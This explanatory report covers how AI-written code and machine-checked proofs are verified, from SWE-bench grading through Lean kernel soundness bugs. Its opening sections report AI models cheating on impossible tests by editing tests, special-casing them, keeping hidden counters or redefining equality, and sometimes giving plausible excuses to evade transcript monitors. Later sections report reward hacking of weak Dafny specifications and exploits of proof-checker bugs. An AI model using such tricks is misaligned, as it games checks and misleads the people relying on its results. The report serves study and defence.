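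GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49%. Models cheated much less on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Because none of these tasks could be passed legitimately, the rates are weak evidence of how often the same models cheat on ordinary work. The models date from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

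The models used four methods:

- They edited the tests. This accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.
- They wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the result it required.
- They kept a hidden count of calls, so that the same input gave different results at different times.
- They redefined equality. GPT-5 once wrapped a value in an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so it matched two different required answers at once.

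The last method works because a test often runs alongside the code it examines and relies on that code's definition of "equal". Making the test files read-only stops a model from editing them but doesn't prevent this method. Read-only access helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, and models still solved about as many ordinary tasks as before. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Hiding tests also doesn't fix weak ones, since SWE-bench already hides its tests and still accepts wrong patches.

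Instructions had a large but uneven effect on cheating. On the conflicting puzzles, replacing a loose prompt with a strict one cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%. Letting models end these tasks by asking for human intervention worked better. GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

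The retry loops described in the previous section can make cheating more likely. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. A second model that reads the transcripts can catch some of the cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 flagged 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where some of the cheating models gave plausible excuses, such as needing to support older versions of the software.

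### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even a correct patch may not be good enough to use, because the project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often project maintainers would reject patches that pass the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of these had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the issue. Maintainers are also inconsistent. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that their projects had already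 merged, and METR's estimate of one half allows for this. The models could not respond to comments, as a human contributor could. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may be out of date.

METR also had maintainers review patches that failed the tests, and they found a valid one for only one issue in 27. Sampling may explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit, since OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR used a small sample from three projects. False rejections seem to be concentrated in a minority of problems.

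FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to turn the maintainer's judgement into a grading scheme. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the method. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing criteria that a patch must meet. Some criteria are "blockers", and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests cover correctness, and other checks cover things that tests usually miss:

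- Models must write tests of their own, and FrontierCode runs these on the old, broken code. They have to fail there, because a test that passes on broken code would not have caught the bug.
- A scope check limits which files a patch may touch and how much it may change.
- A language model reviews the patch for style, design and readability.

In one task, a model had to replace every warning message in a program with calls to a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long message and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was identical, so no test of its behaviour could catch the problem. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each long message would go there. The maintainer required a fix before accepting the change.

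Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, adds larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a careful programmer would infer from the code. For example, if a bug report mentions one function and a similar one has the same bug, the patch should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at release, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The stricter criteria may explain part of the drop, but the tasks are also harder. A patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the score is not the percentage of patches that pass.

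Grading to this stricter standard is less repeatable than running ordinary tests, because a language model judges style and, for some tasks, another one rewrites the tests to fit the names in the patch. Rewriting the tests avoids rejections like the `get_annotation` one, but parts of the grading then no longer come from a checker in this report's sense. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, though Cognition sells a coding agent and made the comparison itself. Each task also takes so much labour that the method is hard to copy for everyday changes. Even the developers' merged code often fell short of the standard. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one that the project adopted.

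### Keeping the model out of the control flow

Many coding agents let the model choose its next step and decide when it has finished. Thompson's proposed guard loop takes these choices away from the model with a "dual-state" architecture. The first state is a record of which guards have passed, which ordinary code keeps and uses to choose the next step. The second holds the model's drafts and the guards' messages. The model can add to the second state but can't change the first, so it can't skip a test, mark a step as done or give itself more retries.

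Thompson tried this on 13 small models with up to 15 billion parameters, running each task 50 times. The tasks were to write a cache that discards the least recently used item, a template engine that fills in placeholders in text, and a password validator with some arithmetic rules. With up to three retries, the success rate of StarCoder2, the largest model, rose from 0% to 66% on the password task. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B never succeeded on the cache or password task, even with retries. For models that could follow the instructions, the loop used 1.2 to 2.1 times the resources of a single attempt. The same tests apparently guided the retries and determined success, so the gains mean that more programs passed the tests, but not necessarily that more were correct.

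The architecture also doesn't protect against bad tests. In a second experiment, the model first wrote tests from a description, which a guard checked only for syntax, and then wrote a program to pass them. The results for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, show how much this mattered:

| Task | One attempt, supplied tests | Up to three retries, supplied tests | Up to three retries, model's own tests |
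|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Template engine | 70% | 98% | 20% |
| Password validator | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The tasks may have differed somewhat between the two experiments, but Thompson traced the password failures to the model's tests. The tests often had the wrong expected results, such as error messages in the wrong order for a password that broke several rules, so a program that followed the description could not pass them. Tests that were too lenient would have been harder to notice, because they would have raised the success rate. Thompson proposes having a person check the tests before the model writes code to pass them.

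## What does a machine-checked proof of a program guarantee?

A formal proof covers every input that the specification allows, not just the inputs that a set of tests tries. The programmer states in logic what the code must do, and a *program verifier* checks a proof that the code always does it. Until recently, writing these proofs took more labour than most projects could spare. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, notes that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for each line of code. Language models can now write much of that proof.

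### Finding the largest number

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny method finds the largest number in an array:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
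    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a *precondition*, which the caller must meet. Here, the array can't be empty. The `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which must hold when the method returns. The first is that no element is greater than m. That alone would allow m to be larger than anything in the array, so the second is that m is one of the elements.

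The verifier can't check the loop round by round, because the array can be any length. The programmer therefore supplies *loop invariants*, statements that hold before the first round and after every round. In this method, they amount to "m is the largest of the first i elements".

Dafny turns all this into logical conditions. For an array of length n, the main ones are:

- If n ≥ 1, the invariants hold when m = a[0] and i = 1.
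- If the invariants hold and i < n, they still hold after one more round.
- If the invariants hold and i ≥ n, the postconditions hold.

This is a proof by induction. The last condition holds because the first invariant gives i ≤ n, so i = n, and the largest of the first i elements is the largest of all the elements. Dafny also generates conditions that the programmer didn't mention, such as that the method never reads outside the array and that the loop ends. The loop ends because n − i shrinks every round and can't fall below zero.

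Dafny then passes the conditions to an automatic solver, usually Z3, which looks for values that would make a condition false. In the second condition, for example, when a[i] is greater than m, the method sets m to a[i], so a counterexample needs an element among the first i + 1 that is greater than a[i]. That element can't be a[i] itself, and it can't be an earlier one, because those are no greater than the old m, which is less than a[i]. No counterexample exists, so this part of the condition holds for arrays of any length.

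If the solver finds a counterexample or stops without an answer, Dafny rejects the method, so it sometimes rejects correct code. For example, deleting the last invariant would not change what the method does, but Dafny could no longer prove that m is in the array, because it uses only the invariants to reason about a finished loop. Much of the work of using Dafny is finding annotations like this one.

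When Dafny accepts the method, the proof guarantees only what the conditions state, and they don't limit how much time or memory the method uses. Dafny checks that other Dafny code never calls `Largest` with an empty array, but if a program in another language does, the proof no longer applies.

### Proofs that a kernel can check

Lean turns each proof into an explicit chain of logical steps for its kernel to check. Dafny users normally trust the solver's result that no counterexample exists. Dafny's trusted base therefore includes the solver and the software that translates code into conditions, both of which are large programs.

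In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers describe a second drawback of solvers. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3 before starting Lean in 2013, found Z3's proofs too brittle for whole programs, because small edits to the code could make a working proof fail. Lean avoids some of this but requires more work, since its users have to supply many steps that a solver would find by itself.

The difference is narrowing. Lean now has a tactic called `grind`, which borrows methods from solvers but produces a proof that the kernel can check. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean, was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks in preliminary tests by Lean's developers.

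### How often models succeed

Bursuc and colleagues use the word *vericoding* for writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their September 2025 benchmark contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a solver-based verifier for the language Rust) and 7,141 in Lean. The specifications come from verification benchmarks, programming puzzles and the documentation of numerical libraries. On most tasks, a model had five tries and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

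| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models | Same measure, on 172 tasks translated into all three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% | 95.9% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% | 77.9% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% | 44.2% |

Differences between the task sets explain part of the gap. The Lean set includes 603 tasks that use a new Lean feature, and all nine models together solved only 8% of these. Without them, the combined Lean rate would be about 33%. But Lean was also hardest on the 172 shared tasks. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models have trained on Lean mainly for mathematics, and that five chances to see the state of a proof are few for a system that people use interactively. Verus code must handle machine integers, which can overflow, while Dafny's integers have no size limit.

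These results count somewhat against de Moura's argument in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He writes that a solver returning only pass or fail gives an AI nothing to learn from, whereas Lean shows what remains to be proved after each step. But the models did much better with solvers, presumably because the solvers did more of the proving. Lean's feedback may be more useful to agents that can query it hundreds of times.

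Bursuc and colleagues added plain-language descriptions to one group of about 157 tasks, and scores fell slightly on average, though the change was not statistically significant. A description can bring a program closer to what its author wanted, but this would not affect the verifier's verdict.

DafnyBench is an easier test. Its 782 programs already have both code and specification, and the model only fills in missing annotations such as loop invariants. In the original June 2024 study, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, solved 68% of the tasks. Bursuc and colleagues reran the benchmark with newer models, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89%. About 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, since many of the programs came from public GitHub code.

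Results from 2026 are hard to compare with these. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed several benchmarks for Lean and Verus, but none has become standard. Better search helps. On a small set of Lean tasks, Tan raised one model's success rate from 46% to 69% by having it split proofs into smaller goals and revise failed attempts.

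The rates are far lower when the model has to write the specification too. VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark, gives the model a programming problem in English and asks for a specification, Rust code and a proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 687 of these problems: GPT-5.5 succeeded on 5.5% and Claude Opus 4.7, with a single try, on 1.9%. The paper's own system, VCG, which runs Opus 4.7 in a loop with a verifier, reached 7.8%. Newer models probably do better. By comparison, the older GPT-5 solved 31% of the Verus tasks in the vericoding benchmark, which supplies the specification.

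### lean-zip

The best-known attempt at verifying realistic software with AI is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, started it as an experiment, and de Moura described the result in February 2026. With little human guidance, Claude first wrote a readable Lean version that passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then stated and proved properties of the code, and began a faster version that it would prove equivalent to the first.

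The main theorem covers every sequence of bytes d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte) and every compression level c:

decompress(compress(d, c)) = d.

The size limit comes from the proof and has nothing to do with compression. Claude's proof needed an upper bound on the number of steps, and Claude picked one large enough for the proof to go through. By June, Lean's developers were showing a version in which the caller sets the limit.

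Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. It also doesn't cover files from other programs, including damaged or malicious files. The library has other theorems about its parts, but the evidence that it can exchange files with ordinary zlib software comes partly from tests.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the library in April 2026. A researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacker, also Claude, would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software malformed input, for a total of 105 million runs, and found two faults.

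The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first. An attacker could use such a file to crash a service that opens archives from strangers.

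The second fault was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on for jobs such as allocating memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. 64-bit arithmetic starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so when n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came out as 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, then let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. Faults of this kind can let an attacker overwrite other data in memory. This one affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) lists a fix on April 14, after which the same request produces an out-of-memory error.

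The fault in the archive reader was a gap in the specification, since nobody had stated what this part of the code should do with a false header or proved anything about it. The runtime fault was in the trusted base. A Lean proof about a program assumes that the runtime carries out the program's operations correctly, much as Necula's proofs assumed that the processor did. The kernel caused neither fault. The two faults were connected, because the oversized request reached the runtime through the unchecked header. A proof that the archive reader rejects impossible sizes would have ruled out that request, though other Lean programs could still have triggered the runtime fault.

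The attack on lean-zip found no input that contradicted its theorems and no memory faults in the library's own Lean code. Developers can fix the runtime and the archive reader without changing the proofs. Similarly, when the CSmith project tested CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, in 2011, it found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization stages.

That is a fair defence of the proofs, but a server crash affects users the same way whichever layer caused it. The fuzzing was also a weak test of the main theorem, because fuzzers mostly detect crashes and memory errors rather than wrong output. The absence of memory errors is probably due more to the Lean language, which prevents most of them in any program, than to the theorem about compression.

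### Proving the wrong thing

The archive reader had no specification. A program that passes the verifier with a specification that requires almost nothing is more misleading.

Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code that a tool then translates into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, the set of short Python problems from the previous section. But about 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, because the model was imitating an example in the prompt that had none. Dafny had proved that these programs would finish and never read outside an array, but not that they would return the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification, which is the standard Vempaty and colleagues propose. That figure is too harsh a measure of quality, since a postcondition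 can be good without such a reference. 93% of the programs passed HumanEval's original tests.

VCG rejects any proof without the reference, but 11% of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs for one set of simple tasks still failed hidden tests, as did 15% of 1,545 for VeriContest problems. Weak specifications are the most likely explanation for many of these failures, but faulty tests or errors in translating Dafny to Rust could account for some.

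Training can teach models to exploit weak specifications. Tan trained open models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them whenever Dafny accepted their programs. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from programs that met a loose specification without doing the intended task. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models respond to error messages, the rate rose only from 9.7% to 31.1%. A model can game a specification just as it can game a test, so de Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed", unlike a set of tests, is true only of the proof itself.

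*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had models write specifications for 1,403 existing C programs, some faulty, given the code and its requirements. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote a specification that was weak or that described what the code did instead of what was required, so the faulty program passed. More elaborate prompts did not fully solve the problem.

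Added assumptions can also make a proof worthless. Suppose a Lean file declares, many lines above a theorem, that n is a natural number less than zero. No such number exists, so any claim follows, including 1 = 2. Rute (2025) warned that an AI could make a worthless proof look convincing by placing "inconsistent variables" before the theorem, though he considered such cases rare so far. He also warned about axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof, but these are easy to find because Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem. A contradictory condition like the one on n won't appear on that list, because it is part of the theorem.

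An audit of published proofs found few problems of this sort. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu examined 635 proofs that two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B, wrote for a set of olympiad-level problems called miniF2F. None had a gap. Eleven of Kimina's 197 proofs used a command that runs compiled code, so trusting them also requires trusting Lean's compiler. The other 624 of the 635 proofs passed the strictest check. A third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, could not be audited because its released files contained only the problem statements, with placeholders for the proofs.

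The theorem statements looked worse than the proofs. An automatic score that compares each formal statement with its English original flagged 15.2% of the statements in DeepSeek's test set as mismatched. Experts in a separate study had found nearly the same overall rate, but the score could still be flagging the wrong statements. The benchmark supplies the statements, so the errors don't come from the provers.

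Translation seems less reliable when requirements are less precise than a mathematics problem. *FCP* (2026) reports that, in a study of hardware requirements, only 45% of well-formed formal versions matched the intended meaning.

A failed proof is little help in finding these errors, and a successful proof is even less help. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that when nobody can prove that a program meets its specification, the specification may be wrong or the prover may be too weak.

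### Checking the specification

The most direct remedy is for a person to read the specification. This is practical because specifications are often much shorter than proofs. Lean-zip's main theorem takes a few lines, and a reviewer who trusts the kernel can skip the proof.

But a reviewer also has to read the definitions that the theorem uses. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a method for finding a maximum whose postcondition is called `MaxCorrect`. Despite its name, the postcondition requires only that the result is not negative, so the method can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Short statements can also be hard to get right. Tan mentions that a team of experts formalizing a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze needed a month just to state the key theorem in Lean.

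For some programs, de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. The model writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. More programmers can then review the specification, because it is ordinary code instead of logical formulas. The plan for lean-zip's faster version follows this approach.

Another check is to test the specification itself. VeriContest turns each postcondition into a small program and runs it on examples of right and wrong outputs. A good postcondition accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones, so `MaxCorrect` fails because it accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. The wrong outputs matter most, because a postcondition that accepts everything passes every test made from right ones. Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's checks to 1,316 of VCG's solutions that had already passed both the verifier and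 the hidden tests. Only 41% had specifications that also passed. The other programs apparently worked, but their proofs established something other than what the problem asked for.

A third approach is to translate the specification back into English and compare it with the original request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two models for this. The first is given only the formal specification and describes what it guarantees. The second compares this description with the request. The separation matters because a model that has just read "remove the first element" tends to interpret the specification that way, even if the specification describes removing the last one. In that example, the first model correctly described removing the last element, and the second flagged the conflict.

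Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in Dafny, Lean and two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Rocq. They made most of the faulty pairs by altering correct ones, and every faulty Dafny contract still passed the verifier. They also reworded many correct statements without changing their meaning, so that a model could not score well just by spotting edits. Each method's score was the average of the share of correct pairs it accepted and the share of faulty pairs it caught. A single model that saw both texts at once scored 80–84%, depending on the language, and the two-step method scored 88–93%.

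Some of that gain came from better instructions. When the single model received the same list of harmless rewrites and common errors as the two-step method, the difference shrank to four to six points. The two-step method mostly reduced false alarms. On Lean, it caught fewer of the faulty statements than the single model with the list, 88% compared with 96%. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to flagged statements. If a person reviews each one, false alarms take up the reviewer's time, but a faulty statement that isn't flagged may never be reviewed.

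Amster and colleagues also tried giving the second model the formal statement as well as the description. With the strongest judge they tested, this variant did about as well as a single model with the list, so back-translation may matter less as models improve. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *FCP* found this for models that wrote formal versions, labelled them and wrote code. If a request is ambiguous, the model that formalizes it and the model that checks the result may choose the same wrong reading, and only someone who knows what the program is for can correct them.

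## Can a proof checker be wrong?

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Extensive testing has never found an exception, and the supposed disproof didn't contain one either. It exploited a bug in the kernel that made it possible to "prove" any statement.

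Here the kernel itself was unsound. In the failures described so far, such as the crash in lean-zip, the kernel worked correctly, and the fault was in a weak specification or in other software.

### What a Lean proof relies on

Lean's *elaborator* turns what a user writes into steps that the kernel checks, so bugs in the elaborator do not threaten soundness. But soundness requires that the kernel apply the rules of Lean's logic correctly and that the logic be free of contradictions.

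There is good reason to trust Lean's logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory, with added axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore be a contradiction in set theory with those axioms, which is a modest extension of the theory most mathematicians already use.

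Proofs also depend on axioms, three of which are standard. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another is the axiom of choice, and the third concerns treating equivalent objects as the same. A user can add more, but Rute advises that every extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how an extra axiom can introduce a contradiction. The command that runs compiled code, which eleven of Kimina's proofs used, adds its result as an axiom. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition on an extreme input. It used that mismatch to derive a contradiction, then used the contradiction to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's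 list of axioms included the extra one. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

The theorem also has to say what people think it says. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

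In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Unlike a mistake that made the theorem too easy, this one would be noticed quickly, because nobody could prove the statement.

Some statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the unusual groups among them. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

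Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code included the main result.

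Finally, the submission must not be able to interfere with the checker. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds it, and these can do anything the user's account allows. An earlier version of the Lean Language Reference warned that building a malicious library could compromise the computer, "after which no further meaningful checks are possible". In the current version, *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to deceive the user or exploit bugs. It classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

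### The kernel bugs of 2026

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that for years, people found very few bugs that threatened Lean's soundness. Joachim Breitner works at the nonprofit that develops Lean. In 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs, and AI-assisted searches found mistakes in several proof assistants, including Rocq and Lean.

On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the bug as fairly harmless. To exploit it, an attacker needed to run a program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

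The Collatz bug, described in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026), was worse than Hulin's because it still worked when someone moved the proof to a clean process and checked it there. The kernel had skipped a check on part of a complicated kind of data-type definition. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", which he had produced with AI assistance. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and released a corrected version that day.

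The disproof also passed nanoda, a separate Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. That bug made it wrongly accept the part of the disproof that Lean's kernel never inspected. Nanoda's maintainers had fixed the bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, so a current copy would have rejected the disproof.

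A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. The remaining checker had a different bug. An accidental false proof would be very unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in two checkers, but someone searching for a proof that does needs to find only one.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs so that a second program can recheck them takes a great deal of memory, and he compared it to towing a spare car that then fails to start. Proof assistants in the LCF tradition don't need to store proofs. Paulson also argued that the systems that do store them put too much into the kernel.

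But two days later, de Moura reported evidence that a second checker can catch a kernel's errors. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes. The system found several, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a false theorem that had fooled someone. Paulson's point about size is harder to answer, and Lean's developers are now trying to make their kernels simpler.

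Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on August 10, fixes five known soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug. Only two of the five could go undetected by a check in a clean process, and only if nobody also ran an up-to-date independent checker.

Exploiting the Collatz bug required a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel, because the elaborator would have caught the error. Some people therefore suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or changing its memory. So the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself, however they reach it.

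### Do models cheat without being asked?

Leonardo de Moura says that AI systems in training sometimes try to exploit the checker. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which a person made an agent look sneaky.

Both could be right. Training that rewards accepted proofs can also reward tricks, as it did with loose Dafny specifications. Breitner mostly sees what agents do after training and would not normally see a company's failed or discarded training runs. The Collatz disproof doesn't settle the question, because a person published it and its author had AI assistance. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug became public just before his proof appeared, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

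Several models cheated on software tests they could not pass honestly, so it isn't safe to assume they would treat Lean differently. But finding a kernel bug is much harder than editing a test, and a model that can find one can often prove the theorem too. The motive hardly matters to someone who receives a proof, because the precautions against a dishonest proof also catch accidents, and they mainly take computing time.

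### Comparing statements and separating the checker

The manual recommends a tool called comparator for suspicious proofs. According to Lean's instructions for the tool, the user supplies a "challenge" file, which states the theorem with a placeholder for the proof, and lists the axioms that the proof may use. The submission is a separate "solution" file that contains a theorem of the same name.

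Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the solution's code can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports the theorem and proof as data containing logical expressions but nothing that a computer will run. Comparator checks that the exported theorem matches the challenge and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. It then passes the proof to Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, to nanoda.

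This stops a submission from redefining a familiar term or attacking the checker while it runs. A person still has to check that the challenge states the right theorem. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator could not stop the Collatz disproof, because the exported proof still contained the expression that the kernel failed to check. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default, with daily updates.

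De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean has come with four additional kernels since October, and that one command runs them all on a user's project. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. The ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer in that case.

### A checker with a proof of its own

Using more checkers makes an attack harder but doesn't rule one out. Breitner therefore wanted a checker with a proof that it could never accept a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working towards this for years with lean4lean but had not finished the proof.

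On July 30, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step in set theory as it went. Each theorem the checker accepted would then come with its own justification, although the checker would not be correct in general. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. But the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

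Its successor, con-leche, has a single proof that covers every run. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, each Lean statement corresponds to a set, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set:

if con-leche accepts p as a proof of S, then [p] ∈ [S],

where the square brackets denote the corresponding objects in set theory. A plain contradiction corresponds to the empty set. The empty set has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction.

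The argument assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The argument also looks circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A kernel bug could in principle have let a bad proof through, but only if it affected that particular proof, and people can recheck the proof with other kernels.

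Even a correct algorithm can fail if the compiler translates it wrongly or the runtime has a bug. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Con-leche and con-ron use different compilers, so de Moura thinks the same compiler or runtime bug is very unlikely to affect both.

The proof doesn't slow the checker down. Con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, and checks all 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But some Lean users are planning libraries of more than a billion lines, and de Moura says the current way of exporting and rechecking proofs won't scale that far.

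### Seventeen million lines

These tools had their hardest test a month later. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the proof came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

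Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the stated theorem?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

The first was unusually easy to answer because Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined. In ordinary notation, it reads:

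for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

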